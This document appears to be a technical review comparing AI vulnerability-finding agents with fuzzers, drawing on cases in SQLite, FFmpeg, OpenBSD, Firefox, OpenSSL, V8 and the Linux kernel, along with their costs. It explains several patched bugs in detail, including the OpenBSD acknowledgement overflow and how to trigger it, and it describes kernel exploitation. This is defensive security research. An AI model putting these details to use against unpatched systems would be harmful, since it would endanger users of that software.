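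`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`

Before it suspected this function, the agent examined two others that the change had affected and adapted a test that came with the change. The test failed because it needed an extension missing from the agent's build, so the agent looked for another table and chose `generate_series`. The resulting query crashed the program through a slightly different bug from the one the agent was looking for. The agent explained the cause accurately only after the crash.

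SQLite's developers had written the oracle themselves, an assertion that the position must be between 0 and 2. The agent's build stopped the program when the assertion failed. Ordinary builds leave out such assertions, so in those the function would have overwritten part of a pointer and then immediately used it, which an attacker could probably have exploited. The developers fixed the bug the day it was reported, before it appeared in an official release.

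Fuzzers had missed the bug largely because of their harnesses. The OSS-Fuzz harness did not include `generate_series`, and another contained an older version of the function without the bug. To see whether this was the only reason, the team ran AFL on the same program the agent had used, with starting inputs that contained both necessary keywords. AFL had not found the bug after 150 CPU-hours. Adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary did not help much either. AFL seemed to find the bug quickly only if it started from a query very close to the right one, because coverage gave it little guidance.

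The 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing were a weak baseline, equal to only about six days on one processor core. AFL is also poorly suited to SQL, because most of its mutations produce queries that SQLite rejects as invalid. The Big Sleep team thought that a fuzzer written for the particular program would probably be at least as effective as its agent.

### Seven thousand entry points

Anthropic regularly tests its models on roughly a thousand open-source repositories from OSS-Fuzz. Each model gets one run on each of about 7,000 entry points into the repositories' code, and Anthropic grades the worst crash the model can produce. The five-tier scale runs from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control over what the program executes next (tier 5).

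The two earlier models in the comparison, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 in one. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5. It crashed about 8.5% of the entry points, compared with at most 4% for the earlier models. The difference at tiers 4 and 5, which neither earlier model reached, matters more for security than the difference in crash rate.

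The 595 crashes may represent fewer than 595 new bugs, because two entry points can lead to the same faulty function, and OSS-Fuzz may already have reported some bugs that no one fixed. Duplicates and known bugs are less likely among the ten tier 5 results, because Carlini and colleagues describe those targets as separate and fully patched.

Anthropic then looked for zero-days. A model that finds a known vulnerability may be remembering it from training, which isn't possible with a bug that nobody has reported.

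### 65,536 slices in FFmpeg

FFmpeg is a library that decodes and encodes video, and researchers have written papers on how to fuzz such libraries. Mythos Preview found a bug in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, one of the most common video formats.

H.264 divides each frame into slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. A filter that smooths the edges between blocks sometimes needs the pixels of a neighbouring block, but may use them only if both blocks belong to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table with the slice number of every block. The bug arises as follows:

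1. FFmpeg first sets every byte of the table to 255. Each entry is 16 bits long, so it now contains 65,535, which stands for "no slice yet".
2. FFmpeg counts the slices of a frame with a 32-bit number and sets no upper limit.
3. An attacker creates a frame with 65,536 slices. Their numbers start at 0, so the last slice is number 65,535.
4. While decoding a block in this slice, FFmpeg compares the slice number with the entry for a neighbouring position outside the picture. That entry still contains 65,535, so the two match.
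5. FFmpeg treats the non-existent neighbour as real and writes outside the buffer.

The choice of marker dates from 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the vulnerability critical, because an attacker can write only a few bytes and would find it hard to build a working exploit.

Real videos have only a few slices per frame, so a fuzzer that starts from them has to add tens of thousands. Coverage feedback does almost nothing to guide it there, because AFL treats all loop counts of 128 or more as the same. It therefore does not favor a frame with 60,000 slices over one with 200, and its trimming may well remove extra slices that it has added by chance. Even at five bytes per slice, the finished file would be over 300 kilobytes.

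None of this matters much to someone who reads the code, because they can work out the exact number of slices needed from the size of the table's entries and write a short script to produce a file with that many.

### Before byte 11 and after byte 20 in OpenBSD

The second bug had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered connections over TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic.

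TCP numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can acknowledge them. Suppose a machine sends bytes 1 to 20, and bytes 11 to 14 get lost. With selective acknowledgement, an extension that OpenBSD added in 1998, the receiver can report that it has bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, and the sender then resends only the missing four. OpenBSD keeps a list of such gaps, which it calls holes. In this example, the list has one hole, starting at byte 11.

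When a new acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD deletes any hole that it completely covers. If the acknowledged range starts after the highest byte acknowledged so far, there must be a new gap in between, so OpenBSD attaches a new hole to the last one in the list. If it has just deleted the only hole, it has nothing to attach the new one to, so it writes through a null pointer and the machine crashes.

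The range has to start at byte 11 or earlier to delete the hole and after byte 20 to create a new one, which seems impossible. But OpenBSD checked only that the end of the range was plausible, not the start. It also compared two byte numbers by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign of the result, which it stored as a signed 32-bit number. Such a number can hold at most 2,147,483,647, and anything larger wraps around and becomes negative.

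Suppose an attacker claims that the range starts at 2,147,483,666, which is 2³¹ + 18:

- 2,147,483,666 − 11 = 2,147,483,655, which is too large and wraps to −2,147,483,641. The result is negative, so the range seems to start before byte 11.
- 2,147,483,666 − 20 = 2,147,483,646, which just fits. The result is positive, so the range seems to start after byte 20.

Both conditions are now true, so OpenBSD deletes the hole and tries to attach a new one.

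In this example, at most about ten of the 4.3 billion possible starting numbers satisfy both conditions, so a fuzzer that picked one at random would succeed at best once in 430 million tries. If the two bytes were 50,000 apart, the odds could be as good as one in 86,000, and a fuzzer can easily make that many tries. But it would also need a harness that sets up a connection, creates exactly one hole, and then sends an acknowledgement that covers it. Coverage feedback would not help the fuzzer find the right starting number for that acknowledgement, because the code takes the same branches for a nearly correct number as for many ordinary ones.

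It is less clear that the OpenBSD bug survived serious fuzzing. Carlini and colleagues describe how FFmpeg was tested, but for OpenBSD they mention only its reputation for security. The bug's age therefore mainly shows that people reading the code missed it.

### The cost of a search

Several hundred runs over FFmpeg cost Anthropic about $10,000 and found several other important vulnerabilities, three of which the developers had fixed by April. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen more findings, none as serious as the acknowledgement bug.

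The run that found the OpenBSD bug cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If one run in a thousand finds the bug, the expected cost of finding it is close to $20,000. The average cost across all of the several dozen findings is a few hundred dollars each. Both figures exclude the cost of checking the results, for which Anthropic hired outside security professionals.

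*Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a much larger search by OpenAI, in which a specialised model confirmed and wrote patches for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user gain higher privileges. OpenAI put the cost at $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per vulnerability. This average is more informative than the $50 figure because it divides the cost of the whole run by everything the run found. But the count is OpenAI's own, and the cost per vulnerability depends on how serious a bug must be to count as one.

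### 271 bugs in Firefox

Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview and used it on Firefox, a browser that Mozilla fuzzes constantly. The model found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives their severity.

| Severity | Bugs | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 180 | 66% | Normal use, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug |
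| Moderate | 80 | 30% | As above, but only if the victim takes unusual and complex steps |
| Low | 11 | 4% | Little harm, such as a safe crash |

Mozilla rates a bug "high" based on symptoms, such as a use of freed memory in an AddressSanitizer report. It assumes that a sufficiently determined attacker could exploit any such bug, so the rating does not mean that anyone has written an exploit. Most of these bugs would not be enough to compromise Firefox on their own, because the browser runs web pages' code in a sandbox, a process with few permissions. Some of the bugs Mozilla has made public would let an attacker who has already taken over the sandboxed process escape the sandbox.

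Mozilla had tried language models on its code before, including GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5, but they only read the code and raised too many false alarms. The new system runs on Mozilla's existing fuzzing infrastructure and can test whether the bugs it suspects are real. Mozilla first used it with Opus 4.6, which also found many vulnerabilities, so the improvement came from the new system as well as from the newer model.

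Throughout 2025, Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox per month. In April 2026 it fixed 423. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. About a third of those 111, or some 37 bugs, came from fuzzing and other established techniques. This suggests that the older methods were still finding bugs at roughly their usual rate, while the agents found several times as many. The comparison favors the agents, because Mozilla had already fuzzed the browser for years and was searching it with a new method for the first time.

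One of the public examples closely resembles the FFmpeg bug. A table cell in a web page can span several rows, and one setting makes it span all the remaining ones. If a page adds more than 65,535 rows, the count doesn't fit in the 16 bits that Firefox reserves for it. The test case is extremely small, but fuzzers had missed the bug for years. Another bug, in Firefox's code for transforming XML documents, was 20 years old.

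Mozilla's account is stronger evidence than Anthropic's totals because Mozilla's own engineers accepted and fixed the bugs.

### Twelve vulnerabilities in OpenSSL

On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL published twelve vulnerabilities. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits researchers at the security company AISLE with finding all of them. Someone else independently found one of the twelve and reported it about a month after AISLE did, according to the advisory (OpenSSL, 2026). By January 2026, OpenSSL had been on OSS-Fuzz for at least eight years, with well over a hundred fuzzers.

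OpenSSL rated one vulnerability high, one moderate and ten low. The most serious was a missing length check, much like the one in NSS. When reading certain encrypted messages, OpenSSL copied a value from the message into a fixed-size buffer even if it didn't fit. It did this before verifying the sender, so an attacker needed no valid key.

Nine of the twelve bugs were bad memory accesses, which a sanitizer or an ordinary crash would reveal, and a tenth made OpenSSL reserve too much memory. The other two caused no failure that a fuzzer would have reported. One was in a command-line tool that signs files. For some signature types, the tool read only the first 16 megabytes of a larger file but reported success, so an attacker could change the rest without invalidating the signature. The other left up to 15 bytes at the end of a message unencrypted if a program called a low-level function in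 an unusual way.

OpenSSL's severity ratings are not comparable with Mozilla's. OpenSSL considers how an attacker could reach the bug in practice, and it rated two writes outside a buffer as low. Mozilla rates bugs by their symptoms, so it would probably have rated both as high.

OpenSSL's records confirm that the bugs were real, but not how AISLE found them. AISLE attributes all twelve to an autonomous analyser. The company has an interest in this description, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much its researchers contributed. According to Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, the company also found three of the four vulnerabilities that OpenSSL published in September 2025 and five of the seven in April 2026.

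### Tests with cheaper models

Only selected partners had access to Mythos Preview, so most researchers could not repeat Anthropic's search. Several instead tested whether other models would recognise the bugs it had found. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small models only the function that contained the bug, with some context. All eight recognised a simple buffer overflow in FreeBSD, another operating system, including one that cost only 11 cents per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The OpenBSD bug was harder. GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole chain of steps, but Qwen3 32B described the code as "robust to such scenarios".

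After a reader's objection, Fort repeated the FreeBSD test with both the vulnerable function and the patched one, giving six models three attempts at each. The models reported the bug in the vulnerable version every time, but they also reported a vulnerability in the patched version in 12 of 18 attempts. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Because most of the models also reported vulnerabilities in the patched code, their perfect detection rate on the vulnerable version is little evidence that they can recognize the bug.

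Fort, whose company competes with Anthropic in this field, concluded that the system around the model matters more than the model. He also said that his test did not cover finding the right function in a large codebase.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) made the task harder by giving five models the entire file that contained the OpenBSD bug. Each model had eight attempts, and none of the 40 was completely correct. When given only the right function, Opus 4.6 explained the bug fully once and partly in the other seven attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it all eight times. The result favours tools that narrow down where to look, which Semgrep sells.

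Results also varied between testers. Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD bug in all three attempts by another company, Vidoc, while GPT-5.4 failed every time, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. In Semgrep's single-function test, GPT-5.4 had identified at least part of the bug in all eight attempts. Such tests reveal little about how a model would perform if it could run the program and learn from its mistakes. Fort's models, for instance, could only read the code and answer.

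De Wachter and colleagues used a small model in a way that tolerates its errors. They searched more than 4,000 C and C++ projects, favouring widely used ones with little record of fuzzing. Simple programs first picked out suspicious functions, such as those that copy data without a length check. The small model then ranked these functions, and stronger agents and people examined the highest-ranked ones. The team confirmed 187 memory-safety bugs.

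On its own, the small model could barely tell a vulnerable function from its patched version. Given one of each, it scored the vulnerable one higher 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its ranking was still useful because it only determined the order in which the other models read the code. The result is less informative about fuzzed code, since the team deliberately searched other code.

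### Baselines, missed bugs and undisclosed findings

No published experiment has given an agent and a good fuzzer the same budget to find vulnerabilities in projects such as FFmpeg or OpenSSL. The closest is *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026), which gave a language-model tester and OSS-Fuzz three hours each on seven libraries. The language-model tester covered 1.7% to 34.5% more lines on five of them, and OSS-Fuzz covered more on SQLite and the image library libpng. But the experiment compared code coverage, which is a poor guide to the number of vulnerabilities, and the two tools may have cost different amounts to run for the same three hours.

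The difference in cost between fuzzing and language-model agents can be large. If Team Atlanta's figures for Jazzer cover all 54 vulnerabilities, they work out to about 5 cents per core-hour. At that price, Google's failed attempt to find the SQLite bug with AFL would have cost about $7.50, and the $10,000 that Anthropic spent on FFmpeg would have bought about 200,000 core-hours of fuzzing.

Even that much fuzzing might have found little. It is about eight hours' work for the 25,000 cores that ClusterFuzz had in 2019, a small addition to years of fuzzing with the same harnesses. A fairer comparison would spend part of the money on new harnesses and input generators, which is how a single researcher found 29 vulnerabilities in GStreamer. The agents also have an advantage because they search second, when the bugs left are ones that fuzzers tend to miss. To test whether fuzzers would gain the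 same advantage, someone would have to run new ones on code that agents had already searched thoroughly.

Agents and fuzzers also work well together. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system in which agents pick out suspicious code and a coverage-guided fuzzer helps test it. The system found 41 new vulnerabilities in 19 OSS-Fuzz projects, and the maintainers had confirmed 26 of them.

It is also unclear how many bugs the agents miss. FuzzingBrain V2 found 36 of 40 vulnerabilities in a benchmark, but a benchmark contains only known bugs. De Wachter and colleagues tested their ranking on 75 published vulnerabilities, and it placed the right function among the first 25 candidates in only 21% of cases. They used a small model with simple tools, so a stronger agent would probably do better.

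The evidence that agents miss bugs in real projects is only suggestive. AISLE found five more vulnerabilities in OpenSSL less than three months after the twelve. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) reports new bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, where Big Sleep had already found some. An agent's report that a file contains no bug is at most weak evidence that the file is safe.

Most of Anthropic's findings were still secret in April 2026 because developers had fixed fewer than 1% of them. Anthropic reported thousands of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Its contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. This agreement supports the total only if the 198 reports are typical of the rest.

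For some of the secret findings, Anthropic published a hash, a short code calculated from the report's text. Once the report is public, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that Anthropic had the same text in April. The hashes do not show whether a bug is real, and they cover only a few of the thousands of findings.

Anthropic has since released newer models, so the April results may understate what agents can now find. In October 2026, it opened an expanded programme that lets security professionals apply to use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026). This should make it easier for outsiders to run the missing comparisons.

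## A fuzzer and an AI agent compared on Chrome's JavaScript engine

In most of these searches, the agents examined code that had already been fuzzed for years. A fairer test would give fuzzers and agents the same new code. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, reported something close to this for V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. He compared Fuzzilli, a fuzzer made for JavaScript engines, with Big Sleep, the agent that had found the SQLite bug in 2024. Over six months they found about the same number of vulnerabilities, but many of these were different. Groß has a stake in both tools, since he created Fuzzilli and announced in a personal post (Groß, 2025) that he was moving to the Big Sleep project.

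### From source code to machine code

A JavaScript engine runs the programs that web pages contain. It first translates the source text into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that an interpreter carries out one at a time. Interpreting bytecode is slow, partly because the interpreter must repeatedly check what type of value it is handling. So when a function runs often, a just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates it into faster machine code while the page is running.

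Groß, Koch and colleagues (2023) explain this in *FUZZILLI* with a function that adds two values. JavaScript does not fix the types of these values in advance, so they could be integers, text or complicated objects. If every call so far has added integers, the compiler produces a version that works only for integers and puts a check, called a type guard, in front of it. If a later call passes text, the guard fails and the engine goes back to the interpreter.

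A compiler that wrongly leaves out a guard creates a vulnerability. In CVE-2018-4233, a bug in the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, the compiler merged several guards without recognising that the variable's type could change between them. The fast code may then treat a number as an object's address, for example, which can let an attacker read or change memory just by getting the victim to open a web page.

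To trigger such a bug, a program has to run the same code predictably many times, so that the compiler starts work, and then break the pattern. Random changes to a file rarely produce a program like this.

### How Fuzzilli changes a program

AFL's byte-level mutations would mostly produce files that the engine rejects immediately. Flipping one bit of the "o" in "function" gives "functinn", which causes a syntax error. A program with correct syntax can also fail early, for instance by calling a piece of text as if it were a function. A fuzzer could wrap every statement in code that catches such errors, but JIT compilers treat wrapped code differently, so many of their bugs would no longer appear.

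Fuzzilli instead mutates programs in its own intermediate language, FuzzIL, and translates them into JavaScript only to run them. The documentation of Fuzzilli includes these two instructions:

`v4 <- BinaryOperation v1 '+' v2`

`SetProperty v3, 'foo', v4`

Together they become `v3.foo = v1 + v2` in JavaScript. An instruction's inputs are always variables, and the program defines every variable before using it. Fuzzilli can therefore swap one variable for another without causing a syntax error. It has five main mutations.

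| Mutation | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Replaces one variable with another | The program stores `v2` in `foo` instead of `v4` |
| Operation | Changes a fixed part of an instruction | `+` becomes `/` |
| Splicing | Copies a self-contained part of another program | Three instructions that calculate the sine of 13.37 |
| Code generation | Inserts new random instructions | A comparison of two existing variables |
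| Exploration | Runs the program to see what a variable contains, then adds a suitable operation | A call to a method that the object turns out to have |

Like AFL, Fuzzilli keeps a program for further mutation if it reaches new code. It also makes a rough guess at each variable's type, because it aims for at least half of its programs to run without an uncaught error. But it ignores these types in two thirds of its input mutations, since making only sensible changes would produce less varied programs. Groß and colleagues tested Fuzzilli for six months on the engines of Chrome, Safari and Firefox and found 17 vulnerabilities.

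### Three counts of the same six months

In the 2026 comparison, both systems looked for bugs in newly added V8 code as part of Google's regular testing. Fuzzilli ran continuously on many machines and usually started testing a change within a few hours. Big Sleep ran once a day, reviewed the latest changes and wrote a test program for any bug it found. Both passed their results to ClusterFuzz, which sorted the crashes and filed reports in Chrome's bug tracker. Groß counted the reports from April 2026, when Big Sleep's automatic runs began, through September.

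| What is counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep leads in the first row partly because it initially reported many configuration and integration problems, such as a fault in the mechanism that blocks unsafe settings in V8. These problems were real but had little effect on users' security. Counting only reports with the vulnerability label removes 78% of Big Sleep's reports and 44% of Fuzzilli's, which puts Fuzzilli well ahead.

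Many of the remaining Fuzzilli reports needed no work from developers. Groß describes one that ClusterFuzz filed on 11 May and closed later the same day because the test program no longer caused a crash. Developers had most likely fixed the same bug under another report. ClusterFuzz had not recognised the duplicate because the two crashes involved slightly different chains of function calls. Selecting only reports with the status "fixed" does not reliably remove such cases.

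Groß therefore counted a vulnerability as actionable only if nobody had marked the report as a duplicate or as intended behaviour, and at least one fix in the code referred to it. This removed 141 of Fuzzilli's 178 reports (79%) and 50 of Big Sleep's 95 (53%). The last row is the most useful because it comes closest to the number of separate vulnerabilities that developers had to fix. A total such as Unit 42's 14,090 findings has not been filtered this way.

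Groß calls the result roughly a tie. If each of the 82 actionable vulnerabilities had been equally likely to come from either system, a gap of eight or more would occur over 40% of the time.

The tie probably does not hold for most other software. Fuzzilli is a specialised tool for JavaScript engines, and V8 has an unusually mature fuzzing set-up. An agent would face much weaker competition on a project like GStreamer, which has two general-purpose fuzzers and 19% coverage. Fuzzilli also had a head start of up to a day on each change. Big Sleep was in its first six months of automatic operation, so its results may improve as Google refines it.

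### How much the two systems overlap

In the bug tracker, 25% of the specific bugs overlapped. Groß notes that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that once developers fix a bug one system has reported, the other can no longer find it. Two reports of the same bug can also be hard to match if the test programs crash in different places.

Groß and his colleagues therefore also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, and estimated that both systems could in principle find roughly 60% of them. Tests on known vulnerabilities can instead overstate a language model's ability, because the model may have seen the bug or its fix during training.

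If overlap means the share of all distinct vulnerabilities that both systems found, a 25% overlap between Fuzzilli's 37 vulnerabilities and Big Sleep's 45 means that they shared about 16. Fuzzilli alone found another 21 and Big Sleep alone found another 29, for a total of 66. If both systems could in principle have found 60% of these 66, there would still be about 26 that only one system could have found. Turning off either system would then lose some of those 26, instead of the 21 or 29 that the tracker data suggest. The higher estimate weakens the case for running both systems, which Groß recommends, but does not remove it.

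Luck can produce a low overlap even between methods that are good at finding the same bugs. In *Agentic Fuzzing*, Park and Yun took 21 bugs that their agent, AFuzz, had found in V8 and reran it five times from the starting point for each bug. The best version of AFuzz found 15 of the bugs at least once but succeeded in only 32 of 105 runs, about 30%. If an agent had a 30% chance of finding any given bug, two independent runs would share only about 18% of the bugs they found between them (0.3² / (1 − 0.7²)). That is lower than the 25% overlap between Fuzzilli and Big Sleep, even though both runs would use the same agent. In reality, some bugs are easier to find than others, which raises the overlap.

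Different language models can also find very different issues. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that the security firm Echo gave three models the same three software packages. Only one of the 121 potential issues came from all three models, and 100 came from a single model. Each model ran only once, and many of the issues may not be real. But the result suggests that a second agent might add as much to the first as a fuzzer would, which Groß's comparison did not test.

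### Bugs that suit one method better

A fuzzer has trouble finding bugs that require programs very different from those in its corpus. Slides from a 2023 talk at the security conference HITCON describe the programs a fuzzer generates as basically one mutation away from the corpus. If a bug requires two changes and the first one reaches no new code, the fuzzer will usually discard the program before making the second. Engineers can help by importing existing JavaScript code or by writing mutations that imitate known bugs.

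AFuzz started from Big Sleep's report of a bug in Maglev, one of V8's compilers, and found the same mistake in another compiler, Turboshaft. Maglev stored the number of inputs to an operation in 16 bits, which can hold at most 65,535. A JavaScript function with 65,534 local variables could exceed this limit. AFuzz triggered the Turboshaft bug with two jump tables of 33,000 entries each, and all 66,000 entries led to the same place.

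The second test program was written in WebAssembly, a low-level code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript, so small changes to the first program would not have produced it. Big Sleep had found the original bug but had apparently missed this variant too.

In 2023, concurrency bugs, which appear only if two parts of a program run in a particular order, were also still hard to find through fuzzing, according to Groß and Smith's announcement of a talk on Fuzzilli. AFuzz found such a race in V8. The Firefox bugs that Mozilla has made public include two that Mythos Preview or another model triggered by exploiting a race between processes.

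There is less evidence about which bugs agents miss. V8's own fuzzers found one of AFuzz's 40 bugs a day before Park and Yun reported it, but that only shows that both methods can find the same bug. Fuzzers would presumably do better where an unusual combination of features causes a failure that is hard to predict from the code, because triggering a bug by fuzzing doesn't require understanding it. Fratric, a colleague of Groß at Project Zero, found such a bug in Internet Explorer's JavaScript engine with Fuzzilli in 2021. At first it appeared only as an occasional null pointer crash, and he had to compare runs that crashed with runs that didn't before he understood the cause.

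Groß's comparison provides little evidence about bugs that do not cause a crash or failed assertion, because both systems reported through ClusterFuzz. AFuzz also counted violations of the JavaScript standard as bugs. For example, it found that V8 rounded numbers on some less common processors by adding 0.5 and then rounding down. This turns 0.49999999999999994 into 1 instead of 0, because the computer cannot store the exact sum and rounds it up to 1.

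Agents may have their largest advantage on such bugs. Maruccia's *Mozilla says Claude AI uncovered over 100 Firefox bugs* reports that when Anthropic tested Firefox's JavaScript engine, many of the vulnerabilities were of kinds that fuzzers typically find, but others were logic bugs that fuzzers often miss. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways to find logic bugs with language models and reports that the simplest methods worked best.

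### Cost per bug

Groß gives no cost per bug for either system. Google has done some work on ClusterFuzz's efficiency but none on Big Sleep's, and it has not tuned either to minimize cost per bug.

Park and Yun gave their agent, AFuzz, a budget of about $1,000 per run. Starting from past V8 bugs, it found between one and eight bugs depending on the setup, or roughly $125 to $1,000 per bug. The lowest cost per bug came from a single agent that did all the work, rather than a series of specialised agents. Without past bugs to start from, about the same budget produced one bug or none.

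Most of these bugs were probably not serious vulnerabilities. In a longer search, AFuzz found 40 V8 bugs, including three duplicates, and Google paid a total of $35,000 in bounties for four of them. If the same proportion held in the $1,000 runs, each vulnerability that earned a bounty would cost roughly $1,250 to $10,000 to find.

Park and Yun also ran Fuzzilli on V8 for 72 hours. It found no bugs and covered 17.85% of the code. This is weak evidence against fuzzing, because Google had already run the same tool on V8 for years. The budgets were also unequal. Team Atlanta's figures imply a price of about 5 cents per core-hour, at which using all 48 cores of one of their servers for 72 hours would cost about $170. In Groß's comparison, Fuzzilli found 37 actionable vulnerabilities, which shows that it still finds bugs in V8 when it runs at scale on new code.

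Team Atlanta's experiment with Java programs came closer to equal budgets. Each triggered vulnerability cost an average of about $12 in the small Jazzer run, $408 in the large one, and $74 with Gondar and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These averages can mislead because they don't show the effect of spending more. The large fuzzing run triggered no more vulnerabilities than the small one, whereas using Gondar instead of the small run cost about $90 for each additional vulnerability. On these figures, it makes sense to fuzz cheaply first and then spend the rest of the budget on agents.

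Using a model to prepare a fuzzer can be much cheaper than using it for the whole search. *Automatic, Expressive, and Scalable Fuzzing with Stitching* (2026) compares three fuzzers that use language models in this way, with model costs of $2.00, $3.46 and $300 per bug. The cheapest, STITCH, found 30 bugs, but two buggy libraries dominated the total. A low cost per bug can therefore reflect an easy target, so STITCH's $2.00 is not comparable with AFuzz's $125 on V8.

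*From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares two ways of using a language model to find vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engines of PDF readers. PDFuzzer is a fuzzer that uses a language model for part of its work, which cost $61 to $92 depending on the model. Having the model write every test program itself cost $76 to $175 and found fewer vulnerabilities. It also took over a minute per program, while PDFuzzer generated 3 to 20 programs per second. The models included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old, and writing test programs is a simpler task than the search that Big Sleep or AFuzz carries out.

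These figures mostly leave out human labour. In an April 2026 post, ASW Podcast asked how much work it takes people to set up and maintain a harness for each method. It suggested that starting an agent takes only a sentence or two, whereas experts had to design a language for Fuzzilli, write its mutations and maintain them for years. That work is easier to justify for a browser engine with billions of users than for a small library, where an agent may be cheaper overall even if each bug costs more in computing.

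## Bug reports and repairs in the Linux kernel and other volunteer projects

A bug report protects users only after someone has repaired the bug and the repair has reached their devices. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and all Android phones, has a long public record of these steps. Google has fuzzed it continuously since 2017 with a service called syzbot. Syzbot emails each bug to the kernel developers and posts it on an open dashboard in real time, as Zou, Li and colleagues explain in *SyzScope* (2022). OSS-Fuzz, by contrast, keeps its reports private at first.

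Programs use system calls to have the kernel do things, such as open a file. syzbot's fuzzer, syzkaller, generates short programs made of these calls. Calls picked at random would mostly fail because many depend on an earlier one; a program can't read from a file it hasn't opened, for example. So engineers describe the calls, the values each argument can take, and how the calls depend on one another. syzkaller builds programs from these descriptions and mutates them, guided by coverage. According to *syzbot dashboard*, a 2018 announcement to kernel developers, if syzkaller finds no bugs in a part of the kernel, the most likely reason is that nobody has described that part.

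Kernel fuzzing uses much the same oracle as fuzzing ordinary programs. KASAN, the kernel's version of AddressSanitizer, catches bad memory accesses, and other sanitizers catch data races and uses of uninitialised memory. syzbot also reports failures of the kernel's own assertions, which carry labels such as WARNING or BUG.

syzbot has reported over 14,000 findings, according to Nogikh and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Fuzzing with Syzkaller*, and it adds about 1,500 a year, according to Nogikh (2026), in *Automating Kernel Bug Fixes*. Bai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Crash-to-Patch*, put the number of fixed bugs at over 7,000, or about half. The other half are not all separate open bugs, because several reports can have the same cause. But the backlog has probably grown a lot since 2019, when *Open syzbot reports by kernel subsystem* sorted about 500 open reports by priority.

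Zou and colleagues illustrate the problem with two averages from June 2021. Developers took 51 days to fix a bug, while syzbot needed less than 0.4 days to report the next one. The backlog grows because developers leave many bugs unfixed. The difference between the averages wouldn't make it grow by itself, because many developers work in parallel. If they fixed every bug in 51 days, about 130 would be open at any time (51 / 0.4).

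Kernel developers are more likely to fix a bug soon if it is new and they know which change introduced it. Nogikh (2025) reports in *syzbot ci* that developers addressed 42% of that year's reports within 50 days if syzbot had identified the change, and 24% if it had not. Part of this difference may be because bugs that are easy to reproduce are easier both to trace and to fix. The fix rate was 52% for bugs less than a week old and 24% for those more than a year old. The median bug was 51 days old when syzbot found it, compared with 5 days in OSS-Fuzz. Google therefore began fuzzing some proposed changes before maintainers accept them. This produced 105 findings between August and early December 2025.

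### Crashes with a low-risk label

Developers receive more reports than they can handle, so they have to prioritize, and they seem to do so partly by the type of error in the report's title. Zou and colleagues found that bugs labelled as out-of-bounds writes took an average of 29 days to fix, while those labelled as out-of-bounds reads took 89.

The title of a syzbot report describes only the first error, because syzbot stops the run there. Stopping makes sense for finding bugs, since any later errors would occur in an already corrupted kernel. But it can hide what an attacker could do with the bug.

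In one case, syzbot reported an out-of-bounds read in the kernel's networking code, which had read a pointer from beyond the end of a table. If the run had continued, the kernel would almost always have crashed a few lines later, because the pointer led to an invalid address. But an attacker can first fill the neighbouring memory with chosen data, so that the pointer leads wherever they want. The kernel then writes to that address and soon after calls a function whose address the attacker also controls. Zou and colleagues wrote an exploit that did this. The kernel developers had taken almost four months to fix the bug and had not requested a CVE.

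The team's system, SyzScope, automates this kind of analysis. It starts from the program that triggers the bug, mutates it, and lets the kernel keep running after the first error. It then uses symbolic execution to check whether an attacker who controls the corrupted memory could cause something worse. SyzScope counts a bug as high-risk if it can make the kernel write to the wrong memory, call a function through a corrupted pointer, or free memory that it should not.

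| syzbot's label | Bugs tested | High-risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-after-free or out-of-bounds read | 287 | 137 | 48% |
| Invalid pointer or BUG | 298 | 21 | 7% |
| WARNING or INFO | 585 | 25 | 4% |
| Total | 1,170 | 183 | 16% |

A bug labeled as a bad read therefore had a nearly even chance of being dangerous, while the other labels were much more reliable indicators of risk. The 16% is probably an underestimate, because SyzScope ran for at most eight hours on each bug and skipped its fuzzing step for bugs that were still open.

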